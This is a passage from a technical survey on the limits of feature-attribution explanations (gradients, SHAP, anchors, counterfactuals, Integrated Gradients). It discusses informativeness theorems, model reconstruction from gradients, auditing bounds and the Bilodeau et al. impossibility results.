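The dispute is about whether other knowledge rules out such functions. Anyone who can read the formula for f knows about the fourth pixel without any map. The weights of a large network also define a formula, but people can't read it in this way, and outsiders often don't have the weights.

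### Before and after the explanation

Günther and colleagues made the argument precise by asking which functions remain possible at each stage. The examiner starts with a class F of all the functions the model could be, given what the examiner already knows. For example, F might contain all decision trees up to a certain depth. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as "is x₁ below 0.3?", and returns a fixed score at the end. Its depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to one input.

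The examiner then learns the score f(x₀) of an input x₀, and after that its explanation E(f, x₀). The functions that remain possible are

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) } after the score, and

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) } after the explanation.

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, meaning that it excludes at least one function. This condition is easy to meet, and an explanation that meets it may still provide no information about the classifier's scores on other inputs. For example, a decision tree's score is constant within box-shaped regions, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero excludes only trees with a boundary exactly through x₀. Shifting that boundary slightly gives a tree that fits the explanation and has the same scores on any random sample of other inputs.

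Günther and his co-authors therefore call an explanation informative only if it excludes some pattern of outputs on other inputs. Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a random sample of inputs, and let F|S be the set of all lists of scores (g(z₁), …, g(zₙ)) that functions g in F can produce on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

Pr( F_explain|S is smaller than F_predict|S ) > 0.

An explanation method is uninformative if, for samples of any size, with probability 1, every list of scores that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

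Being informative is a weak requirement. An explanation meets it by restricting the model's behaviour in even one small region where a random input has some chance of falling. Günther and his co-authors consider it necessary for a useful explanation, but not sufficient.

Whether an explanation meets the condition also depends on what the examiner already knew. If the examiner knew only that the model is linear, the gradient at one input is informative, because together with the score it determines the model completely. If the examiner also knew that every weight is 1, the gradient adds nothing.

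### Changing a gradient without changing a prediction

Suppose the examiner knows only that the model is differentiable. Let g be any differentiable function with the same score as f at x₀, and take any random sample of other inputs. The proof builds a third function, g̃, which has the gradient of f at x₀ and the outputs of g on the whole sample:

1. Choose a distance ε smaller than the distance from x₀ to the nearest sampled input. With continuous features, this is possible with probability 1.
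2. Within ε/2 of x₀, let g̃ equal f.
3. Further than ε from x₀, let g̃ equal g.
4. In the thin shell between, join the two smoothly.

The function g̃ has the same explanation as f at x₀ and the same outputs as g on the sample. Since g was arbitrary, the gradient does not rule out any list of outputs.

The function g̃ may have to be very steep in the shell, so one might hope that a known limit on steepness would help. It doesn't. For functions whose gradient is continuous and never longer than some limit, Günther and his co-authors add a ripple to g instead:

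g̃(x) = g(x) + (1/k) · sin( k (∇f(x₀) − ∇g(x₀)) · (x − x₀) ) · φ(x).

Here φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at x₀ and falls to 0 before reaching any sampled input. The ripple is never higher than 1/k, but its slope at x₀ equals the difference between the two gradients, however large k is. In one dimension, adding sin(5000x)/1000 to a flat function changes its value by at most 0.001 but raises its slope at zero from 0 to 5. With a narrow enough bump and a large enough k, the new function also stays within the limit on steepness.

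The construction is even more damaging for digital images. Two different images differ by at least one brightness level in some pixel, so a small enough ball around an image contains no other image. Changing the classifier only inside that ball can give its gradient at the image any value without affecting its output on any other possible digital image.

For Integrated Gradients, the alteration has to cover a tube around the line segment from the baseline to the input. A random input has no chance of lying exactly on the segment, so the tube can be thin enough to miss the whole sample.

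### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP depends on the model over a much larger part of the input space. With continuous features, the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the average score over the population and the scores of inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. With probability 1, a random input shares none. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled input, assign any score inside it, and adjust scores elsewhere to preserve the average, without changing the SHAP values.

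The same holds if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, as long as each is a tree of unlimited depth. This is the most favourable case for SHAP, because each feature's SHAP value then equals its contribution minus its average contribution.

Anchors with a precision below 1 fail for a similar reason. A precision of 0.95 allows 5% of the box, measured by probability, to have another label. Small enough regions around the inputs of any finite sample fit within that 5%, so any labelling of the sample remains possible. If the precision is 1, the whole box has the same label and the explanation is informative.

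Günther and his co-authors also study counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is an input, usually similar to the original, that gets a different label. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if her account had held $10,000 more. A counterfactual alone doesn't determine the label of any input except itself and x₀. But if the method guarantees that the counterfactual is the closest input with a different label, every input closer to x₀ must have the same label as x₀.

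| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited steepness; any polynomial | steepness and curvature both have known limits |
| SHAP | any decision tree | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | any decision tree, with precision between 0 and 1 | the precision is exactly 1, or the tree's depth has a known limit |
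| Counterfactual | any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | it is the closest one, or the model is a tree of limited depth |

### Explaining every image in the test set

Examiners rarely look at only one map, but Günther and his co-authors prove that the negative results in the table still hold for any finite number of explanations. For gradients, they place a separate small ball around each explained input. An examiner with gradient maps of all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would know the network's outputs on those photographs, but the maps would not rule out any further list of outputs on a new random sample.

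Anchors need the extra condition that their boxes do not overlap. Two imperfect anchors that overlap can together imply that some region has only one label, which is already informative.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) argues that an explanation of a whole model, when fitted to a sample, may miss how features interact on inputs outside the sample, because in high dimensions a sample covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs.

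Averages over a whole population can support stronger conclusions than explanations of a finite sample. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives conditions under which a small average SHAP value justifies ignoring a feature. Both the SHAP values and their average must be computed over an extended distribution, in which each feature varies independently of the others. If that average is close to zero, some function that ignores the feature is close to the model.

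For the four-pixel classifier, this would justify ignoring x₄ on every recombination of pixel values from the test population. None of those recombinations has a fourth pixel brighter than 0.5, so the conclusion does not extend to (0, 1, 0, 1).

### When an explanation does constrain other inputs

A gradient becomes informative when it cannot change too fast from one input to the next. Suppose the examiner knows that, between any two inputs, the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between them. Then for any inputs x and y,

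| f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · (y − x) | ≤ (β/2) ‖y − x‖².

The gradient now limits the score at every other input, though the limit loosens with the square of the distance. Take an input with score 1, a gradient of length 2, and β = 10. The label is guaranteed to stay positive for a distance of 0.69 in the direction of the gradient and 0.29 in the opposite direction. With β = 1,000, these distances shrink to 0.047 and 0.043, which are nearly equal, so the gradient adds little.

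A known limit on curvature would exclude the four-pixel classifier f, because its gradient jumps from 0 to 30 when the fourth pixel passes 0.9, but it might not exclude a smoother function with the same fault. For example, replacing the last term of f with 5 · max(0, x₄ − 0.5)² gives a classifier that satisfies the limit with β = 10. This classifier still has the same gradient maps as g on all test images, and it gives (0, 1, 0, 1) a score of −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, which is a positive label.

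Suppose (0, 1, 0, 0.5) is one of the test images. Its score is −1 and its gradient is zero for the fourth pixel, so by the inequality the score of (0, 1, 0, 1) is at most −1 + β/8. An examiner who knew that β was below 8 could be certain that the second image gets a negative label without running the classifier on it. People hope to draw this kind of conclusion from a map, but it requires a bound on β, which no map contains.

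Shallow trees are informative for a different reason. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ endpoints, each with one score. Some samples require all 2ᴷ endpoints, so the tree has none left to satisfy the explanation.

The closest counterfactual needs no assumption about the model's simplicity. For the test image (0, 1, 0, 0.5) under the original f, the nearest inputs with a positive label are about 0.43 away, near (0.01, 0.99, 0, 0.93). Almost all of the change is in the fourth pixel, so the counterfactual reveals that pixel's effect. For (0, 1, 0, 0), the nearest positive inputs lie just past (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.71, and the counterfactual does not reveal the fourth pixel's effect. It still guarantees that every closer input has a negative label, but that guarantee does not cover the hidden region.

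A closest counterfactual can reveal the hidden pixel because finding it requires searching inputs outside the test set. But it is hard to guarantee that a counterfactual is the closest. Practical programs look for some nearby input with a different label and cannot prove that it is the nearest. Without that proof, the explanation is again uninformative. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that Anchors, too, provides its probabilistic guarantee only heuristically.

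The difficulty is partly computational. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction and sets that can change the prediction when altered, which are closely related to perfect anchors and closest counterfactuals, respectively. For a single input, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any bounded factor of the best one, even for quite simple models.

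An alternative is to report how far an explanation remains valid. Günther and his co-authors prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast it changes within that radius.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, a weighted sum). For these networks the limit can even be zero, because they are exactly linear within each region where the same units are active. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) describes how to certify a distance around an input within which the gradient stays constant, and how to train networks so that this distance is larger. Within that distance, a gradient map completely describes the function. But *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found that in simple networks trained in the normal way, these regions were too small for any meaningful guarantee.

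*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026), by some of the same researchers, turns this idea into a format for users. It proposes that providers state on a card which conclusions an explanation supports. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant without savings. The advice from an ordinary counterfactual would be to save 100 marks. The card adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as she does not open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job or another dependant might change the decision. These extra statements come from analysing the model itself, which is easy for a shallow tree and very hard for a deep network.

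### Certainty and probability

An explanation is informative under this definition only if it excludes a pattern of outputs with certainty, even when the alternative function g̃ can depend on the sample. This strictness matters in practice because a real model exists before anyone draws the sample.

Suppose an anchor has a precision of exactly 0.95, and an examiner draws 20 random inputs that satisfy it. The anchor does not rule out that all 20 have the opposite label, but the probability of this is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. An explanation can therefore be uninformative in the sense of the theorem and still be an excellent guide to random inputs from the distribution on which its precision was calculated.

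SHAP can be defended in a similar way, though less strongly. The SHAP values at one input add up to its score minus the population's average score, so the average can be calculated from the values and the score. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the average is 0.2, at least 20% of the population must have a positive score. This is information about other inputs, although no finite sample of scores can contradict it.

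Gradients are no more informative from this perspective. The ball in which g̃ differs from g can be so small that a random input almost never falls into it, so a differentiable function with a given gradient can behave in almost any way on almost all of the population. Günther and his co-authors leave a version of their theory with high-probability conclusions to future research.

Bilodeau and colleagues also restrict their claims to tabular data, where each feature is a separate property such as age or income. The construction for gradients also works for images, as explained above. Their proof for SHAP does not directly apply to images, because it assumes that a random input shares no exact feature value with x₀. Each photograph has 150,528 numbers with only 256 possible brightness levels, so two photographs will almost always share some values. They have a separate theorem on whether SHAP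 and Integrated Gradients can be used to answer questions about changes to the input.

The most important objection is that trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Training does not produce ripples of height 0.001 around the inputs someone later chooses to explain. If researchers could describe the functions that training does produce, they could use that description as F, and explanations might be informative. Nobody has a tight enough description to be useful, and the experiments with metamers and Level Set Traversal show that ordinary networks have many invariances that people would have excluded as implausible. Still, real networks could be regular enough for maps to carry a lot of information, and there is direct evidence that some are.

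### Rebuilding a model from its gradients

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied how many gradients an outsider needs to copy a secret model. One gradient is enough for a linear model without a constant term, because the gradient is the list of weights.

They also give a procedure for a network with one layer of h ReLU units,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, Aᵢ · x).

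Unit i switches on when x crosses the flat boundary Aᵢ · x = 0. Between boundaries the gradient is constant, and crossing the boundary of unit i changes it by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. The procedure picks a random line through the input space and finds each place along it where the gradient changes by repeatedly halving an interval. The difference between the gradients on either side gives the weights of one unit, except for the sign. Another 2h evaluations of the network determine the signs.

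The total is on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features. Without gradients, the total would be at least on the order of h times the number of features. The proof requires the vectors Aᵢ to be linearly independent, so the network cannot have more hidden units than input features.

The procedure succeeds where maps of test images fail because the searcher chooses the inputs and knows the form of the model. The four-pixel classifier has a similar form. A search along the line from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1) would find the jump in its gradient at x₄ = 0.9, to within 0.001, after about a dozen queries. The searcher wouldn't need to suspect the fourth pixel, since a flat boundary spans the whole space and almost every line crosses it if extended far enough. In deeper networks, the boundaries bend and can enclose small regions that most lines miss. Milli and her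 co-authors leave open whether their result extends to networks with one more layer.

For practical networks they used a simpler approach, training a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients on a random selection of images. They then tested the copy on 10,000 other images from the same collection. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, copies reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, or with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. For the same kind of network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, it took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output-only queries. The advantage was smaller for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where reaching 75% accuracy took a tenth as many queries with gradients as without.

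These results suggest that something does exclude at least some of the alternative functions. Adding gradients could not have saved so many queries if they carried no information beyond the outputs. But the test images came from the same collection as the queries. A copy of the four-pixel classifier, trained on the gradients of its test images, could turn out to be g. It would then match f on all further test images but disagree with it completely about (0, 1, 0, 1).

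In a follow-up experiment, the researchers queried the networks on random noise instead of images, then tested the copies on real images. After 10 gradient queries, the copy of the MNIST network reached 84% accuracy on digits, compared with 71% after 10,000 output-only queries. On CIFAR10 the figures were 50% and 11%, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Gradients at very unusual inputs can therefore reveal a good deal about how a small network behaves on ordinary ones. An examiner with maps of ordinary images needs to infer behaviour on unusual inputs, which the experiment did not test.

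### How many queries an audit needs

An outsider may also have to ask whether the explanations are true. A company that screens job applications has a motive to give explanations that make its model look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who receives only the model's decisions and explanations for randomly drawn applicants.

Here, an explanation is a region around the input together with a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. An anchor fits this format directly, and a gradient map fits if read as a linear function that holds near the input, but SHAP does not fit. The auditor must estimate how often the simple classifiers are too inaccurate within their regions.

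To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. Let λ be the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of applicants needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With substantially fewer, every auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and some set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with close to this number.

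The regions can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that limit is about one data point in 1.2 billion.

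The researchers have no proof for saliency maps of photographs, but they argue that the weights in such a map follow the objects in one picture so closely that the corresponding linear function would hardly work for any other natural picture. The researchers conclude that auditors need more access to the model, perhaps including its weights or training data.

Auditors who can choose their queries can learn much more if the provider is honest and the question is narrow. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as pen markings on an X-ray. For a linear classifier, the auditor needs only one closest counterfactual. The shortest path to the other label runs parallel to the weight vector, so the feature matters if and only if the counterfactual changes it. In the worst case, anchors may provide no more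 information than labels alone, though typical anchors reduced the number of queries in experiments.

The same researchers describe a test that uses no explanations and works for any model. The auditor draws random pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected feature and checks whether the classifier labels the two inputs differently. If it does so for at least 1% of such pairs, about 300 pairs are enough to find one with 95% probability.

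### What a random sample does support

The number 300 comes from a calculation that applies to any kind of failure. Suppose a classifier fails on a fraction p of a population. The probability that n independent random inputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an examiner sees no failure, the values of p for which this probability is below 5% become implausible, which leaves an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

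The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. For 20 images without a failure, it gives a limit of 13.9%, whereas 3/n gives 15%. For 50,000 images without a failure, the limit is 0.006%.

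Many failures are possible even within that limit. A system that processes a million images a day could fail on 60 of them daily, and a random sample of 50,000 images would still have about a 5% chance of containing no failures.

This conclusion requires no assumptions about the classifier or its complexity. The examiner needs only the classifier's labels and the correct labels, so the maps do not affect the limit. However, the images must be a random sample. Twenty images that a developer picked because they make good illustrations would not support this limit.

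The same calculation applies to maps. If none of 300 randomly chosen maps highlights the background, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the maps in that population do. This bound doesn't show what the classifier would do if the background changed.

A count of wrong labels also misses correct labels that the classifier gives for a bad reason. If every wolf in the population stands in snow, a classifier that answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow will label every wolf correctly, however many random images are drawn from that population.

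The limit on the failure rate applies only to the population the sample came from. If the correct label is positive exactly when the first pixel is brighter than the second, the four-pixel classifier makes no mistakes on its test population. An examiner who checks 50,000 random images from that population will correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.006%. In a population where the fourth pixel is always white, the same classifier labels every image positive, so it is wrong half the time if half of those images should be negative.

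## What an attribution score says about changes to the input

People often consult an attribution map to find out how one change to the input would affect the classifier's output, which is a narrower question than how the classifier treats a whole population. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have helped, and a radiologist wants to know whether the diagnosis would change without the watermark in the corner of the X-ray.

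Readers commonly answer such questions with two rules: a positive score means that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero means that the feature doesn't matter. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) gives the first rule when it says that positive SHAP values "increase the prediction". *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* also takes a positive attribution to mean that the feature generally increases the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of the second rule from an analysis of cancer trials, in which Liu, Rizzo and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a trial's measure of survival.

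The four-pixel classifier is a counterexample to both rules. Around the test image (1, 0, 0.5, 0) its score is x₁ − x₂, so brightening the second pixel lowers the score. SHAP gives that pixel +0.5, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives it 0. Both values are correct. The SHAP value means that the score is 0.5 higher with a black second pixel than with an average one. The Integrated Gradients value is 0 because the second pixel is also black in the baseline. Both attributions compare the feature's present value with its baseline value, whereas the two rules are about what happens when the present value changes.

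For a linear function, the reader can correct for this. The SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its present value and its average, so dividing 0.5 by 0 − 0.5 gives the weight, −1. Bilodeau et al. proved that no such correction exists for richer models.

### Completeness and linearity

Their theorems cover every attribution method that has two properties. Let μ be the baseline, now a probability distribution over inputs, which may also consist of a single input. Let φⱼ(f, μ, x) be the score that the method gives to feature j. Completeness, already described for Integrated Gradients with a single baseline input, takes this general form:

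Σⱼ φⱼ(f, μ, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model:

φⱼ(f, μ, x) = φⱼ(fⱼ, μⱼ, xⱼ),

where μⱼ is the distribution of feature j in the baseline. Together, the two properties determine every score for such a model:

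φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

This formula does not include the slope of fⱼ at xⱼ, so two functions with the same value at xⱼ and the same average over the baseline get the same score, even if they behave differently near xⱼ.

Interventional SHAP is complete and linear. Integrated Gradients is also linear, and it is complete under certain smoothness conditions. Lerma and Lucas worked out these conditions after finding that the original claim of completeness was false in general. The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorems do not apply to it.

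### An example with one feature

For the model f(x) = x² − x, with a baseline spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, the average output is 1/3, because x² averages 1/3 and x averages 0. At x = 1 the output is 0. Since the model has only one feature, every complete method has to give that feature the score 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

The slope is 2x − 1, which at x = 1 equals +1. Someone who wanted a higher output and went by the sign of the score would lower x, but at x = 0.9 the output is −0.09, while at x = 1.1 it is 0.11. The same function also breaks the rule about zero scores, in both directions:

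| x | Output | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.33 | +1 |
| −0.26 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.58 | 0 |

At x = −0.26 the output equals the average, so the score is zero, even though the output is more sensitive to x there than at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the score is the largest in the table, but a very small change to x has almost no effect on the output.

In this example, we can still work out the slope from the score because we know the formula for f. The theorems concern a reader who knows only that the model belongs to some large class.

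### Opposite behaviour with the same score

Two hypothetical models each take a single input feature t, which might be an applicant's rescaled income. The baseline is t = 0 and the applicant has t = 0.5.

A(t) = 2t

B(t) = 3t − 5 · max(0, t − 0.4)

Both models output 1 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline, so every complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. A higher income raises A's output, but B's output rises to 1.2 at t = 0.4 and then falls, so at t = 0.5 a higher income lowers it. B is simple enough for a network with one ReLU unit and a direct connection to compute.

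The score can also change while the behaviour near the applicant stays the same. Replacing the part of B to the left of 0.4 with a steeper line that rises from −6 to 1.2 changes the score to 1 − (−6) = 7 but leaves B unchanged between 0.4 and 0.6.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this construction into a general theorem (their Theorem 3.4), which rests on two assumptions for a feature j and a distance δ:

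1. The feature can take values beyond xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ, and the baseline has some probability of falling in that outer part of its range. For SHAP, one training example outside the interval is enough.
2. The class of possible models contains every function that behaves in the way under study within the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

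Under these assumptions, for any behaviour g on the interval and any number φ, the class contains a model that behaves exactly like g whenever feature j is within δ of xⱼ, and to which every complete and linear method gives the score φ. The proof constructs this model by adjusting the slope of the line outside the interval until the average over the baseline equals g(xⱼ) − φ.

### Reading a map as a test

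Bilodeau and his co-authors treat reading a map as a statistical test. The reader starts with a null hypothesis, such as "raising this feature raises the output", and an alternative, such as "raising it lowers the output". A test is any rule that converts the attribution scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

The quality of a test depends on its specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, or 1 minus the rate of false alarms (type I errors). Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, or 1 minus the rate of misses (type II errors). The paper swaps the names of the two errors, but its formulas are standard. Each number is a worst case, the lowest value over all models in the class for which the relevant hypothesis is true.

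A reader who ignores the map and rejects at random with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. These always add up to 1. The main result, Theorem 3.3, is that under the two assumptions, no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method does better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Models A and B show why a test's sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1. Both give income a score of 1, and suppose the test rejects the null hypothesis with probability r when it sees that score. The null hypothesis is true of A, so the specificity is at most 1 − r. The alternative is true of B, so the sensitivity is at most r. Theorem 3.4 provides such a pair of models for any two behaviours that a reader might want to tell apart.

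The result applies directly to the applicant and the radiologist. The applicant wants to know whether the output would be higher, on average, if the feature went up a little or if it went down a little. This problem is known as algorithmic recourse. The radiologist wants to know whether the output depends on a spurious feature, one that has no real connection with the task. A test for this must distinguish models whose output stays constant as the feature changes from models whose output changes by at least ε.

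The theorem implies that the scores alone cannot guarantee that readers will be right more than half the time. Readers may still do better than that on the models they actually have, because specificity and sensitivity are worst cases.

### Very small changes

The plain gradient is the slope at the input itself, so for any differentiable model with a nonzero slope, it correctly predicts the direction in which the output moves when the change to the input is small enough. At t = 0.5, the gradients of A and B are +2 and −2, and B's gradient is valid down to t = 0.4.

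SHAP and Integrated Gradients give A and B the same score, however small a change to the input the reader is considering, because that score depends on the output at t = 0. A method that takes more of the model into account can therefore be worse at describing how the model behaves near the input.

How small a change to the input must be for the gradient to be informative depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result on gradients as if one distance worked for a whole class of models, but they prove it by choosing a distance for each model separately. No single distance works for all differentiable functions. This fits the finding by Günther and colleagues that gradients are informative only if the reader knows how fast they can change.

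The same contrast appears outside machine learning, in graphs of arguments that support or attack one another. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) measures how much each argument contributes to the difference in strength between two conclusions. The sign of a gradient score always matches the effect of a small increase in the argument's initial strength on that difference. Shapley scores and scores based on removing the argument can be positive even when any small increase reduces the difference.

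### How often the sign misleads

A and B may have been chosen to make the two rules fail, and the rules might work for most models. Bilodeau and his co-authors first address this objection by averaging over a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The function x² − x is the member with n = 2 and a = 1. The impossibility theorem does not apply to this family because their second assumption does not hold for it.

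They explain each model at x = 1. Suppose the baseline has mean 0, and let m be the average of Xⁿ over it. Then

score = a(1 − m) − 1, and slope = na − 1.

The signs differ when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). If m is between 1/2 and 1, this range includes all numbers from 1/2 to 2, and the probability that a is between 1/2 and 2 is 28.6%. The signs can differ only when a is positive, so the probability that they differ is below 50%. Proposition 3.10 therefore bounds this probability between 25% and 50%. The evenly spread baseline in the earlier example has m = 1/3, just outside the range the proposition covers, but for n = 2 the signs still differ for 24% of models.

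The proposition as printed omits a condition it needs, that the baseline has mean 0. If the baseline is the single point 0.8 and n = 2, then m = 0.64 is within the required range, but the signs differ for only about 2% of models. This baseline is close to the explained input and on one side of it, so the score is roughly the slope times a short distance. How far the sign can be trusted evidently depends a good deal on where the baseline is.

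### Experiments with trained networks

The second reply is a set of experiments on ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples per network. They scored every non-categorical feature for the tabular data and ten sampled pixels for the images.

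To find the right answers, they ran the networks on 20 copies of the example for each feature, varying only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. In the recourse task, the correct direction was the one with the higher average output. In the spurious-feature task, the network counted as sensitive to a feature if its output varied by more than the 80th percentile of the variation measured on 100 other examples.

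The tests followed common practice. For recourse, a test predicted that raising the feature would help if its score was above a threshold. For spurious features, it predicted that the classifier was sensitive to the feature if the magnitude of the score was above a threshold. The researchers tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate, so random guessing appears as a diagonal line.

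SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better than guessing, but often did not. On images, all methods were close to guessing. The researchers suspect that networks trained on simple tables are simple too, so a gradient stays valid over a larger distance. They got similar results when they varied the features by as little as 1% or as much as 50%.

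These networks were trained in the usual way, so the results answer the objection about contrived models. But part of the failure may come from how the recourse test uses the scores. With the average as baseline, a linear model gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its difference from the average. About half of all values are below average, and for those the score and the weight have opposite signs. The test's results would therefore look like random guessing even on a linear model, even though a more careful reader could recover the model's weights exactly.

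This may also explain why the researchers generally got better results from Integrated Gradients when the baseline set every feature to its minimum rather than to zero, which was the average for the tabular data. No value is below the minimum, so with that baseline a linear model's attributions always have the right sign.

The theorem applies even to careful readers, because it allows a test to use the scores in any way and to take the input and the baseline into account. The experiments tested only the usual reading. They are good evidence that this reading fails on trained networks, but weaker evidence that a better reading could extract nothing from the scores. The explanation does not work as well for the images, because black is already the minimum brightness. With a black baseline, however, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, regardless of what the network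 would do if the pixel became brighter.

### Evidence that the scores carry some information

Some recent experiments are more favourable. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests whether attribution methods can find the words that drive a language model's decisions. On 100 texts, two versions of SHAP ranked the words better than a simpler method that deletes one word at a time. In a closer study of one small model, SHAP and LIME also beat random rankings. The measure of success was how much the decision changed when the top-ranked words were removed or restored. SHAP and LIME compute their scores from deletions like these, so the experiment tests the scores on the kind of change they are designed to measure. It doesn't test what would happen if a word became stronger or weaker.

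*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same result for features inside a language model. Across 100 sentences, SHAP values for the individual sentence predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output better than values averaged over many sentences did. Agreement was modest, about 0.14 in the linear version of the experiment.

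A feature can also be important without having a consistent direction of effect. *φ-Table* (2025) used synthetic data, so the true role of each feature was known. Many of the features that SHAP ranked as important had no clear direction. One was built to have a symmetric effect, like x² around zero, so raising it raises the output on one side and lowers it on the other.

### When the readings are justified

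In response to the impossibility theorems, *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that SHAP succeeds on every such test for a class of models if and only if the models have no interactions between features, meaning that the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. The result applies to the version of SHAP that uses expected scores given the known features.

The function x² − x has one feature and so no interactions, but it does not contradict this, because Enouen and Liu treat the SHAP value as a function over all inputs. Plotted against x, the score is x² − x − 1/3, a curve with exactly the same slope as the model. A reader can use the whole curve to work out the effect of any change to x, but not the single score of −1/3 at x = 1. Enouen and Liu's theorem is therefore compatible with that of Bilodeau et al.

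Enouen and Liu also propose a practical check, which is to train an additive model (a sum of single-feature functions) on the same data. If it matches the network's accuracy, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. Additive models, sometimes with added terms for pairs of features, often do match the best results on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap in an experiment on classifying photographs of birds. This check tests the dataset, so it could miss interactions that the network uses but the task does not require. Comparing the additive model with the network's own predictions, which they also suggest, tests the network more directly.

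When features interact, even a plot of many attribution scores does not reliably show how changing one feature would affect a prediction. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts heart disease. They plot the SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values rise with age. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model would assign this patient a higher risk at an older age, but the predicted risk falls when the researchers increase only the patient's age.

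By completeness, the change in the prediction equals the change in the sum of all the SHAP values, but the plot shows the SHAP value for only one feature. Changing age may also change the SHAP value for another feature, such as chest pain during exercise, by enough to outweigh the effect on the plot. Each SHAP value depends on its own feature alone only if the model is additive.

Günther and his co-authors suggest that providers add the missing information. The provider varies age directly for every patient in the neighbourhood, records how each prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the plot. The doctor can then read the plot as a reasonably good description of the model's behaviour there if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

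Other researchers have questioned completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops it as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so a method can give one feature a huge positive score and another a huge negative one that cancels it. The paper proposes a stricter condition that rules out such cancellation. That condition would not help with A and B, where there is only one feature and so nothing to cancel.

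### Asking the model directly

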